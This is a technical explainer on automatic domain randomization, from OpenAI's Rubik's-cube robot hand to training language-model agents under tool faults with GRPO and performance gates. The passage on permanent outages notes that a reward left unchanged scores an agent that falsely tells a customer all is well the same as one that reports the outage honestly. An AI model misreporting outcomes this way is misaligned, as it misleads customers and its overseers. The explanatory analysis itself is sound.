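# Automatic domain randomization and the training of language-model agents to withstand tool failures

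## What are domain randomization and tool faults?

Domain randomization trains an agent, such as a robot's control program, in many randomly varied versions of its environment so that it copes with conditions it has not seen. In the basic version, an engineer sets the ranges of variation by hand. Automatic domain randomization (ADR), which OpenAI introduced in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, widens or narrows each range according to how well the agent performs at the limits of that range.

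Language models have since become agents too. They carry out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that look up a record, change a booking or send an email. A tool fault occurs when a call returns an error or when its result is late, missing, partial or wrong. Some researchers now train language-model agents with such faults, much as roboticists train robots under varied physics.

### Learning from reward

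Both kinds of agent can learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* describes this as a loop. The agent observes its environment, often only partially, and takes an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the environment's new state. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward.

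The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent has observed. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. NVIDIA's *Key Terminology* also uses the word for the record of that attempt, the ordered list of states, actions and rewards that the training program learns from.

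### The gap between simulator and reality

A policy for a complex robot needs more rollouts than a physical machine can easily supply, so roboticists train in simulators. But simulators get the physics wrong, and the resulting mismatch is called the simulator-to-reality gap. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) lists friction and elasticity among the properties that are extremely hard to measure and model for objects as complicated as a cube or a hand. A policy trained in a single simulated world can come to depend on that world's exact friction, and then drop the cube when real fingers grip a little less well.

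Domain randomization trains a policy across many inaccurate simulations instead of trying to find one accurate simulation. Before each rollout, the training program draws values for friction, mass and other parameters from their ranges, and the policy must act under those values. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) formalize this in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*. Let *m* be an environment, *p* the distribution that training draws *m* from, and *J*(π, *m*) the expected total reward of a policy π in *m*. Domain randomization looks for the π that maximizes the average of *J*(π, *m*) over environments drawn from *p*. This objective doesn't refer to the real world, but the hope is that if *p* is broad enough, the real world will be like another environment drawn from *p* for the policy.

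The choice of *p* therefore matters a great deal. Vuong and colleagues observed that earlier researchers chose it by hand and kept it fixed throughout training. To test how much this choice matters, they trained two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker, in one physics simulator and tested them in a second, which stood in for reality. They started with a default distribution centered on the first simulator's own values, then used a search procedure to adjust it to raise the score in the second. Policies trained on the adjusted distribution scored higher than those trained on the default, by an average of 102% for Hopper and 80% for Walker. The smallest gains over five repetitions were 28% and 19%. The experiment used no physical robots, and the default was a guess made without domain knowledge, so an expert's hand-picked ranges might have left less room for improvement. The search also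 needed scores from the target environment, which a robot builder may have few opportunities to collect.

Choosing randomization ranges by hand is hard because, as OpenAI noted, too much randomization makes learning difficult and too little hinders transfer to the real robot. A policy trained on a narrow range of friction stays brittle. If the range is very wide from the start of training, the untrained policy drops the cube in nearly every rollout and has almost no successes to learn from.

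### When every attempt fails

A language-model agent's policy is the language model itself. *TRACE* (2026) describes a kind of rollout in which the model alternates between writing text, calling tools and reading the results until it gives a final answer. The reward usually comes only after that answer, from an automatic check of the outcome, so the whole sequence of decisions gets a single score.

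A single score means little without something to compare it with. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate how well the agent should be expected to do. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common in training language models, drops the second network and runs several rollouts of the same task, which serve as one another's yardstick. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) gives the formula for a rollout's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the agent did:

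advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight rollouts succeed with reward 1 and six fail with reward 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training pushes the policy toward the actions taken in the successful rollouts and away from those taken in the failed ones.

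If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question on which eight rollouts yield no correct answer and no learning signal. Eight successes are equally uninformative. Learning therefore concentrates on tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, which is why *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls GRPO a natural curriculum.

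An agent that succeeds half the time will fail all eight rollouts of a task in about one group out of 256. If faults lower its success rate to 5%, every rollout fails in about two groups out of three, and the computing time spent on those groups is wasted. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the relative test score of the model in training. This doesn't establish that the failures lowered the score, since a weaker model also fails more problems outright. But the arithmetic alone shows that the roboticists' problem with wide ranges applies here too.

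### One order and four faults

A simple errand shows what tool faults look like to an agent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop where an agent serves customers using 15 tools. Suppose a customer has ordered a one-liter steel water bottle and wants a smaller one. The agent finds the customer's account by email address, looks up the order, and looks up the product to find the other size and its price. It states the change, gets the customer's agreement, and calls the tool that modifies the items. The shop's rules allow that call only while the order is "pending", and only once per order. The reward is 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires, and 0 otherwise.

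The shop's tools are deterministic and, as built, reliable. They return errors when the agent makes a mistake, such as asking for an order that does not exist, but the tools themselves are still working correctly. Services outside a simulation are less reliable. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an article in the Amazon Builders' Library, attributes failed calls to servers, networks, load balancers, software, operating systems and operator mistakes, and describes building systems that never fail as impossible.

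In a **timeout**, the agent asks for the change and no answer arrives within the time limit. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that the call may have failed before it ran, may still be running, or may have finished without the result being visible yet. Retrying is right in the first case but risks doing the work twice in the other two. The shop's once-only rule happens to prevent a double change, although an agent that retries might take the resulting refusal to mean its first request failed. A payment service with no such rule could charge the customer twice.

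Checking the order before retrying often shows whether the first request went through, but not always. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services. When a request had gone through and only the acknowledgment was lost, the strongest models, told to act exactly once, duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still in flight, they duplicated it in 56%, because their check found nothing and they sent the request again. A better remedy in that case is to build the tool to use an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the service can recognize a repeat and ignore it.

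With a **rate limit**, the service refuses the call because too many have come in too short a time. The standard response on the web is status code 429, which Nottingham and Fielding (2012) defined in *Additional HTTP Status Codes* and which may include how long to wait. The order is unchanged, and the agent should wait and then try again. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that agents called the same tool three or more times in a row after a fault in up to 22.2% of trials, though rarely with identical arguments. The standard also permits a busy server to drop the connection instead, which looks to the agent like a timeout.

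**A stale record.** The product lookup succeeds but returns a copy saved before a price change. The agent quotes the wrong price difference, and if the task requires the correct figure, the reward is 0 even though the right bottle is on its way. This is a silent fault, a plausible result that is wrong, out of date or incomplete. Timeouts and rate limits are explicit faults because the tool returns an error.

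Silent faults are much easier to miss. In Kraishan's trials of six models, agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when a tool returned an explicit error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of that 58.8% probably reflects false alarms that happened to coincide with a real error. Staleness may be the hardest case. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out of its benchmark of silent errors because recognizing an old value takes earlier or dated evidence, which the agents did not have. Training might teach an agent to check the price against a second source, but only if the shop keeps one.

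In a **permanent outage**, the tool that modifies orders never comes back. Li lists the proper response as stopping and reporting the problem, and the simulated shop has a tool for passing the customer to a human. But the reward still compares the database with one in which the bottle has been changed. No rollout can reach that state, so all eight rollouts in the GRPO group score zero. Unless the designers change what the reward counts as success, a rollout in which the agent explains the outage honestly scores the same as one in which it assures the customer that all is well, and training does not teach the policy to prefer either.

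### How often, how late, how lasting, how harmful

Fault injection has several settings that are easy to confuse. One is the fault rate, the probability that a fault affects a given tool call. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies rates from 0 to 0.5 at each step of a task, so longer tasks are more likely to have at least one fault. The bottle errand takes four calls. If faults are independent, about a third of rollouts will have at least one fault at a rate of 0.1, and about three quarters will at a rate of 0.3.

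Delay is how late a result arrives. It varies continuously, but its effect may change abruptly. If an agent has a 30-second limit, a 29-second delay only makes it lose a little time, but a 31-second delay causes a timeout.

Persistence is how long a fault lasts. Transient faults disappear on a later try, persistent ones last for the whole task, and intermittent ones come and go. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues mined 57,240 discussion threads from the public code repositories of tool servers to learn which faults are common. Of the failures they used to build their fault mix, 91.3% were persistent and 0.75% transient. They treat that mix as a stress test because bug reports over-represent failures that last, since few people report a timeout that clears up on the second try.

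Severity is how much a fault reduces the chance of finishing the task, regardless of how often the fault occurs. It depends partly on where the fault occurs. If a timeout on the product lookup clears at once, the agent only has to make one extra call, but if the same error repeats without end on the final call, the agent fails the task. It is far from obvious whether the kinds of fault can be ranked in a single order of severity.

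Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, treat the problem as a simulator-to-reality gap, because agents are trained and tested with clean tools but deployed with unreliable ones. They also tried a fixed form of domain randomization, training one small model on a mix of misspelled requests, distracting tools and misleading tool descriptions that did not widen as training went on. This closed about 27% of the gap on runtime errors such as timeouts and rate limits, which were absent from the training.

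ADR widens the range of training conditions in small steps whenever the agent copes at the boundary, and this widening is harder to apply to tool faults. A small step in friction has a clear meaning because friction is a number, and a robot hand that copes at one value has probably learned most of what it needs at the next. Fault rate and delay are numbers too. But there is no midpoint between a rate limit and a stale price, and learning to wait out a rate limit is poor preparation for doubting a price that looks plausible. It is unclear whether ADR's rule still works when the next step is a different kind of failure.

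## How does automatic domain randomization decide when to widen a range?

ADR tests the agent at the edge of a range, averages the scores and compares the average with two fixed thresholds. It widens the range if the average is above the upper threshold and narrows it if the average is below the lower one. Applying this rule to a tool fault rate takes a few lines of arithmetic and reveals some weaknesses that are harder to see with a robot hand.

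### The algorithm

OpenAI started from a single environment with no variation. For the hand's control policy, engineers measured the physical robot and set the simulator's parameters to match. Each parameter has a range with a lower and an upper boundary, and at the start both boundaries sit at the calibrated value. The training program then repeats a loop:

1. With probability p_b, the boundary sampling probability, it runs a test rollout. Otherwise it runs an ordinary training rollout, drawing every parameter from its current range.
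2. For a test rollout, it picks one parameter at random, picks its lower or upper boundary with equal chance, and fixes the parameter at that value. It draws all the other parameters from their ranges as usual. This is boundary sampling.
3. It adds the agent's score to a buffer kept for that boundary alone.
4. Once the buffer holds m scores, it averages them and empties the buffer.
5. If the average is at least t_H, the high threshold, the boundary moves outward by a step Δ. If the average is at most t_L, the low threshold, the boundary moves inward by Δ. Anything in between leaves it where it is.

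A rule like this, which changes the difficulty only when measured performance crosses a threshold, is a performance gate.

The paper's pseudocode leaves the direction of the last step implicit. It has one line for success, which adds Δ to the boundary, and one for failure, which subtracts it. Applied literally to a lower boundary, these lines would narrow the range whenever the agent did well. The surrounding text describes a distribution that expands as performance improves, so the intention is clear. *DeXtreme* (2022), which used ADR to train a different robot hand to turn a cube, has separate lines for the lower and upper boundaries, so success moves the lower one down and the upper one up.

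For the hand's policy, OpenAI set p_b to 0.5, m to 240, t_H to 20 and t_L to 10. The score was the number of goals, such as rotations of a face, that the hand achieved before it dropped the cube, ran out of time or reached 50. An average of 20 was enough to widen a range, so the ranges could grow while the hand was still far from the maximum score. OpenAI also used ADR to train the vision network that located the cube. The score for that network was the percentage of images on which every estimate fell within its error limit, and the thresholds were 70% and 30%.

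The step Δ was 0.02 on an internal scale, which a formula converts to physical units. For cube size, the formula multiplies the default size by e^(0.15λ), where λ is the internal value. One step changes the size by about 0.3%, or less than a fifth of a millimeter on a cube 57 mm wide. A boundary starting at zero would need 200 steps to reach the maximum OpenAI allowed.

Someone still has to choose p_b, m, Δ and the two thresholds, although OpenAI lists freedom from manual tuning among ADR's main benefits. The *DeXtreme* team chose a separate step size for every parameter, accepting extra tuning in return for more stable training. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) reports trying five low thresholds, from 10% to 90% of the high one, in a re-implementation of ADR. Tuning these settings is still much less work than choosing dozens of ranges by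 hand.

In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) argue that ADR's boundary tests bias the policy toward the boundaries, and that ADR needs considerably more rollouts than ordinary domain randomization. OpenAI also trained the hand's policy on its test rollouts, so half of the training took place with some parameter at an extreme. The bias is probably mild with dozens of parameters, because each test fixes only one of them, but it would be strong if the only parameter were a tool fault rate. If half of all rollouts use the maximum rate and the rest draw uniformly between zero and the maximum, the average rate in training is three quarters of the maximum.

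### The distribution and its entropy

The program draws each parameter independently and uniformly from its own range. If low₁ and high₁ are the boundaries of the first parameter and there are d parameters, the distribution of environments is a product:

P = U(low₁, high₁) × U(low₂, high₂) × … × U(low_d, high_d)

where U(a, b) is the uniform distribution from a to b. The product form keeps the bookkeeping simple, but the gate never checks whether the agent copes with several extremes at once.

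OpenAI summarizes the breadth of this distribution in one number, the ADR entropy. A uniform distribution has a constant density of 1 divided by its width, so its entropy is the logarithm of the width. For independent parameters the entropies add up, and dividing by d gives an average that allows comparison between setups with different numbers of parameters:

ADR entropy = (1/d) × [log(high₁ − low₁) + … + log(high_d − low_d)]

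Entropy is calculated with the natural logarithm and measured in nats per dimension. A single fault rate ranging from 0 to 0.05 has an entropy of log 0.05, or about −3.0. Doubling the range to 0.10 raises this by log 2, to about −2.3. A range of zero width, like those at the start of OpenAI's training, has an entropy of minus infinity. *DeXtreme* calls the measure a rough proxy because it doesn't account for how hard each parameter makes the task.

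### A fault rate under the gate

Suppose a language-model agent is learning the water-bottle errand, which takes four tool calls. The program varies the fault rate, which currently ranges from 0 to 0.05. Let Δ = 0.05, t_L = 0.5, t_H = 0.8 and m = 20. For an ordinary rollout, the program draws a rate from the range and applies it to every call. For a test rollout, it sets the rate to 0.05.

| Average of 20 test scores | What the gate does | New range |
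|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | moves the upper boundary out | 0 to 0.10 |
| 0.62 | leaves it in place | 0 to 0.05 |
| 0.45 | moves the upper boundary in | 0 only |

In each case, the program empties the buffer and starts collecting again. An average of 0.62 is possible only if the score gives partial credit, because the average of 20 pass-or-fail results is always a multiple of 0.05. If the average is 0.45, the agent then trains only on clean rollouts until it scores at least 0.8 on them.

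*DeXtreme* has already used ADR to widen a probability in this way. The parameter was the chance, at each time step, that the policy would receive the previous reading of the cube's position instead of the current one, which resembles receiving a stale record. ADR widened its range from 0–0.05 to 0–0.47.

For a fault rate, the designer should fix the lower boundary at zero and test only the upper one. OpenAI's ranges began at a calibrated value and grew in both directions, so each boundary was a departure from familiar conditions. A fault rate begins at zero, which is both its easiest value and its minimum. If the program also tested the lower boundary and the agent did badly on rollouts without faults, the rule would raise that boundary to 0.05, removing the easiest conditions just when the agent needed them.

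Low fault rates can also make the gate widen the range too early, because most rollouts then contain no fault. At a rate of 0.05, all four calls go through without a fault 81% of the time. An agent that succeeds in every rollout without a fault and fails in all the others would therefore have a true success rate of 0.81 at this boundary, just above t_H. The gate would widen the range in about 69% of checks, although the agent had learned nothing about faults. The agent's success rate would drop to 0.66 at a fault rate of 0.10 and to 0.52 at 0.15, so the gate would eventually stop widening the range. One remedy is to count only test rollouts in which a fault occurred.

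### How often the gate makes a mistake

An average of 20 scores is a noisy estimate. Its standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the true success rate. For pass-or-fail results, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives this as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of scores. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the standard error is about 0.09. The gap between the two thresholds is 0.3, only a little over three standard errors.

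The usual way to turn a standard error into odds assumes that averages follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method usually understates the uncertainty, often dramatically, when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. For pass-or-fail scores, the exact odds are easy to calculate from the binomial distribution. The gate widens the range after 16 or more successes out of 20 and narrows it after 10 or fewer.

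| True success rate at the boundary | Chance of widening | Chance of narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 59% |
| 0.60 | 5% | 24% |
| 0.65 | 12% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 24% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 0.90 | 96% | under 0.1% |

An agent with a true success rate of 70% is below the 0.8 standard, yet it passes almost one check in four. About one check in four also takes away part of the range of an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, even though 60% is well above t_L.

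Repeated testing makes this worse, because an agent stuck at 70% will eventually get a lucky batch. On average the boundary moves after three or four checks, and the first move is outward about five times out of six. The wider range is harder, so the success rate at the new boundary drops, and a mistaken narrowing becomes more likely than a mistaken widening. If the agent has stopped improving, the boundary will drift back and forth around the point where widening and narrowing are equally likely, which in this example is a success rate of about 0.65, midway between the thresholds. So an upper boundary of, say, 0.30 doesn't show that the agent succeeds 80% of the time at a fault rate of 0.30.

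In real training runs, the policy keeps changing while the buffer fills, so the average mixes scores from several versions of the agent. The 20 rollouts may also be related, for instance if several attempt the same task, as they do in a GRPO group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error.

A larger buffer makes the checks much more reliable. With OpenAI's buffer size of m = 240, the standard error at a success rate of 0.8 falls to 0.026, and an agent that succeeds 70% of the time would pass less than one check in a thousand. But each decision takes twelve times as many test rollouts as with a buffer of 20.

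The low threshold matters because it lets the gate undo a widening that happened by luck. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on automatically generated puzzles, using a gate with no low threshold. Training starts at the easiest level. When the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the highest level so far, the program adds another level and resets its counts. Once the window of levels reaches a maximum width, its lower end moves up too. A level added by luck stays even if the model does poorly on it, so the model has to catch up.

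### Why wide ranges might teach an agent to adapt

OpenAI's idea was that a policy with memory might use its first few actions to find out what kind of environment it is in, and then adjust. ADR could instead work more simply, by finding a policy cautious enough for every condition in its ranges.

The hand's policy was an LSTM, a neural network that carries numbers called its hidden state from one moment to the next. Training fixes the network's weights, but the hidden state keeps changing when the policy runs on a robot. OpenAI argued that a network of finite size can't memorize a separate solution for every environment if the environments are varied enough. If no single fixed way of acting works in all of them either, as OpenAI assumed, the network must learn to identify its surroundings as it acts. OpenAI called this emergent meta-learning, meaning that the policy learns how to learn without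 explicit instruction.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives theoretical support for this argument. It models a task in which the agent gets a randomly chosen environment and isn't told which. The best policy for such a task generally depends on what has happened so far, even though the best policy for a known environment doesn't. The paper then bounds how much reward this policy loses compared with one designed for the real environment. If there are finitely many possible environments and they can be told apart, the loss over H steps grows no faster than the cube of log H, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero as H grows.

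The proof assumes that the real environment is among the simulated ones, that training finds the best policy, and that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. Without the last condition, the loss can grow in proportion to H. A simulated shop that allows only one change per order violates that condition, because an agent that tries the wrong change can't undo it. An agent can safely identify a fault by trial and error when it is looking up a price, but doing so is much less safe when it is moving money.

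OpenAI looked for adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube 50 times. The time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds, settling at roughly 4 seconds. Some of that gain came from the awkward random position in which each trial began. Erasing the hidden state partway through a trial is a cleaner test because the cube and the physics stay the same. When OpenAI did this, flips immediately slowed and then sped up again. When it instead disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined.

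A small separate network was trained to predict from the policy's hidden state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of a rollout and later exceeded 80%, although nobody had trained the policy to record cube size. Accuracy for mass was only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less for the task.

These experiments are good evidence that the policy adapts, but weaker evidence that diversity is the cause. OpenAI compared four policies at increasing levels of ADR entropy and found that the accuracy of the guesses about size rose from 68% to 83%. But the policies with higher entropy had also trained for longer, which might have improved their memory by itself. The policy with the lowest entropy had trained for less than a day, and the third of the four for more than 13 days.

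Experiments on transformers, the networks behind language models, separate the two better. A transformer's memory is its context, the text or data it has received. For an agent, this includes the results of earlier tool calls. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to infer a linear function from examples in the context. Each function corresponded to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and training used only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the model did well only on functions like those in training. Above that angle, it handled every direction about equally well, including those it had never trained on. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes a similar change from memorizing to generalizing as training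 tasks become more diverse.

This is what OpenAI's hypothesis would predict, but the training range had to be wide. In ten dimensions, about 94% of directions lie within 120 degrees of a given one, so the model generalized to the remaining directions only after training on nearly all of them. The models trained on narrow ranges also beat a standard general-purpose method on their own kind of function when given only a few examples. All the functions were linear, whereas tool faults have no such common form.

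### What the method assumes

ADR needs the values of each parameter to have an order, because it tests only the ends of a range and assumes that an agent that copes there also copes in between. Zeng and colleagues built this property into their puzzles. Every easier problem is part of some harder one, so a model that can sort eleven numbers can also sort ten. Levels still aren't comparable across different kinds of puzzle, and the highest level reached after 400 training steps ranged from 0 to 12 depending on the kind. For tool failures, ADR's assumption suits a fault rate better than a list of fault types, which has no natural order.

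Widening a range this way can take many rollouts. Widening the fault rate's range from 0.05 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05, for example, takes nine successful checks. With p_b at 0.5 and m at 20, those checks need about 360 rollouts even if the agent passes each one at the first attempt. With m at 240 they need about 4,320, and testing six fault types separately would multiply either figure by six. The *DeXtreme* team could simulate 16,384 hands at a time on each graphics processor, but Zeng and colleagues note that generating rollouts is typically the bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models. Their gate reduces the number of extra rollouts needed by reusing ordinary training rollouts that happen to fall at the highest level.

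The thresholds also affect how much compute training takes. When an agent succeeds 80% of the time, about 17% of GRPO groups of eight rollouts contain only successes, and these groups contribute nothing to training. At 90%, the figure is 43%. A stricter threshold makes the agent more reliable before the range widens, but wastes more rollouts in the meantime.

The gate uses the average score to measure how well the agent copes with the varied condition. That score is reliable when a simulator records the cube's exact position or a program checks a finished Sudoku against the rules, but tool faults can make it a poor measure of skill. If more than 20% of the test tasks contain an outage that makes success impossible, even a perfect agent has a true success rate below 0.8, and its range will widen only by luck. A low score also doesn't show that the faults caused the failures. At a fault rate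 of 0.05 on the four-call errand, fewer than one rollout in five contains any fault. If an agent averages 0.45 there, most of its failures probably occur on rollouts without faults, so narrowing the range would do little to help it.

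## What did automatic widening achieve on real robots?

Policies trained with ADR did much better on physical robots than policies trained in ranges that engineers had set manually. In OpenAI's best-controlled comparison, a robot hand turned a block to an average of 13.3 targets in a row after ADR training, against 2.7 after training in fixed ranges. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the performance gate, which ties the growth of the ranges to the agent's scores. ADR's ranges also grow gradually and end up wider than the fixed ones, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

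### Turning a block

The hand had to turn a block to a target orientation. Getting within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) counted as a success, and a new target then appeared. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. Trials on the robot were expensive, so OpenAI ran only ten per policy. It also ran 500 simulated trials per policy, using the hand-picked ranges.

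| Policy | Training time | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the robot (± standard error) | Median on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier hand-tuned system, as first measured | – | 43.4 | 18.8 ± 5.4 | 13 |
| The same policy, run again in 2019 | – | 33.8 | 4.0 ± 1.7 | 2 |
| Fixed manual ranges | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 |
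| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | months | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | months | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42 |

The large ADR policy can be compared directly with the policy trained on fixed manual ranges, because the two had the same network, settings, computing power and training time and differed only in their training environments. The ADR policy's lead of 10.6 successes is nearly three standard errors, and the best of the ten trials with manual ranges (11 successes) fell short of the ADR policy's median. In simulation, by contrast, the policy trained on manual ranges scored slightly higher, though it was tested on the same ranges it had trained on.

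OpenAI tested only one policy of each kind, so the standard errors cover variation between trials but not between training runs. That matters because the *DeXtreme* team later found that policies trained with the same randomization but different random seeds varied a good deal on the real robot.

The manual ranges were also out of date, because OpenAI had chosen them for its earlier system and didn't retune them after changing the hand and the simulator. The earlier policy dropped from 18.8 successes to 4.0 on the new setup. So the experiment shows that ADR can spare engineers a round of retuning, which had previously taken months, but not that it beats ranges carefully tuned for the new setup.

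The more impressive comparison, 32.0 successes against 18.8, is uncontrolled because the XXL policy trained for months at a larger scale and OpenAI also changed the network, the training settings and the simulated environment. The 18.8 also understates what hand-tuning had achieved. *DeXtreme* lists another result for the earlier system, 26.4 successes with the hand's wrist locked. The XXL policy beats that by 5.6, which is less than the standard error of its own average.

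Range width probably explains only part of the improvement among the ADR policies. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of one training run, so the effect of width again can't be separated from that of training time. From XL to XXL, ADR entropy rose from 0.305 to 0.393, meaning the ranges were about 9% wider on average, and successes on the robot doubled. A 9% increase in width is unlikely to have done that by itself, and with ten trials per policy, some of the difference may be luck.

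### Does it help to start narrow?

OpenAI separately tested the effect of widening the ranges gradually, entirely in simulation. It trained four new policies from scratch, each on the fixed ranges that the small, medium, large or XL policy had reached, and compared them with a policy trained while ADR widened the ranges from zero. All the runs lasted equally long, and OpenAI tested the policies throughout training on the hand-picked ranges.

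The ADR run reached a high score much sooner than any of the others. Among the fixed runs, the policy learned more slowly when the ranges were wider, which fits the problem described earlier. OpenAI suspected that a hard enough task with wide enough ranges would prevent learning altogether, but the experiment did not test this.

This comparison is better evidence for widening the ranges gradually than the robot trials are, because the fixed runs used ranges that ADR had found. But the test somewhat favored narrow training. Its hand-picked ranges were much narrower than the widest training ranges, so the XL run spent much of its time on conditions that the test never included. A policy trained that way might learn slowly but still perform better on a real robot.

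OpenAI also reported no run in which the ranges widened on a fixed schedule, such as by the same amount every few hours regardless of the scores. If a policy trained that way had learned as quickly as the ADR policy, the benefit would have come from the gradual growth, and the gate would be only a convenience.

### What "solving" the cube meant

An existing program computed the sequence of moves to solve the Rubik's cube, and the policy controlled the robot hand's fingers to carry them out. The policy turned only the top face, because that was far easier than turning the others. To turn a different face, it first flipped the whole cube to bring that face to the top.

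In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and applied a fixed scramble of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, 43 steps in all. OpenAI counted a completed scramble as a solve because applying the scramble is as hard for the fingers as undoing it. Starting from a solved cube also meant that people didn't have to scramble it correctly before each trial. The sequence was demanding because 26 quarter turns is the most that any cube position requires, and very few positions require that many. The hand had up to 128 seconds for each step.

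| Policy | How the system read the cube's faces | Mean steps completed (± standard error) | At least half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed manual ranges | sensors in the cube | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, XL | sensors in the cube | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, XXL | sensors in the cube | 26.8 ± 4.9 | 60% | 20% |
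| ADR, XXL | cameras only | 12.8 ± 3.4 | 20% | 0% |

Each row again covers ten trials, so the 20% means two completed scrambles. A third trial ended after 42 steps, one short of the full sequence. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly lie between about 3% and 56%.

In the first four rows, cameras tracked the cube's position, but a modified cube with built-in sensors reported the angles of its faces. When the cameras also measured those angles, the best policy averaged fewer than half as many steps and never finished the scramble. A motion-capture system still tracked the fingertips.

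Only the first two rows form a controlled comparison. Both policies trained for two weeks with the same computing power, and neither came close to half a scramble. ADR roughly doubled the number of steps completed, but from a very low base. The policies that solved the cube trained for months, and by the end OpenAI had used about 13,000 years of simulated experience on the task. During those months, OpenAI also improved the simulator, the network and ADR itself, copying the policy's skills into each new network to preserve progress.

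Some of those changes had a large effect on their own. On a simplified cube with only two moving parts, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face turns on the real hand, while one trained after OpenAI had recalibrated the simulated fingers averaged 14.3. This roughly threefold gain is as large as many of those in the table, and it came from making the simulator more accurate. Domain randomization is meant as an alternative to that approach, but in practice OpenAI needed both. The XL and XXL policies also had almost identical ADR entropy on the cube (0.467 and 0.479), so range width can hardly explain the difference between their scores.

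The vision network, which OpenAI trained separately on simulated images, needed randomization but gained little from widening it automatically. Without any randomization, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images. Training with fixed, manually chosen ranges reduced the error on real images to 7.8 degrees, and ADR reduced it to 7.5 degrees with about the same training time.

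### Changing the conditions mid-trial

If the policy identifies its surroundings as it acts, a sudden change should worsen its performance for a while. OpenAI tested this in simulation by interrupting trials after the 10th and 30th flips of the cube. It averaged the time per flip only over trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in the hardest environments would have dropped out of the average early, and the average time would have fallen even if the policy had learned nothing.

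The first kind of interruption, erasing the policy's memory, slowed the flips only briefly. It also caused almost no extra failures, because the cube was already sitting well in the hand.

In the second kind, OpenAI kept the memory but suddenly gave friction, cube size and other physical properties new random values. The flips slowed and then recovered much as before, but the policy was more likely to fail than when its memory was erased, probably because it kept acting on what it had learned about the old physics. A language-model agent faces a similar risk when a tool breaks halfway through a task, since its context still contains results from when the tool worked.

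For the third kind, OpenAI disabled a random joint and compared the result with trials in which the joint had never worked. A policy that lost the joint partway through never quite reached the performance of one that had started without it. Perhaps its memory had already adapted to a healthy hand, or perhaps it had less time to adjust to the damage. Neither policy performed as well as one with all the joints working, so adapting made up for only part of the loss.

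People put a rubber glove on the physical robot hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. Training had included none of these disturbances, but the hand still managed several turns and flips under each, which shows that the policy could tolerate some unfamiliar conditions. OpenAI did not count successes or repeat the tests with the policy trained on manual ranges, so these demonstrations do not show that ADR was the reason.

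### A cheaper hand and a parallel gate

*DeXtreme* comes closest to independently replicating the block experiment. Its team, mostly at NVIDIA, used three ordinary cameras without motion capture, and a four-fingered hand that costs about a tenth as much as OpenAI's. Its best policies trained for two and a half days on eight GPUs.

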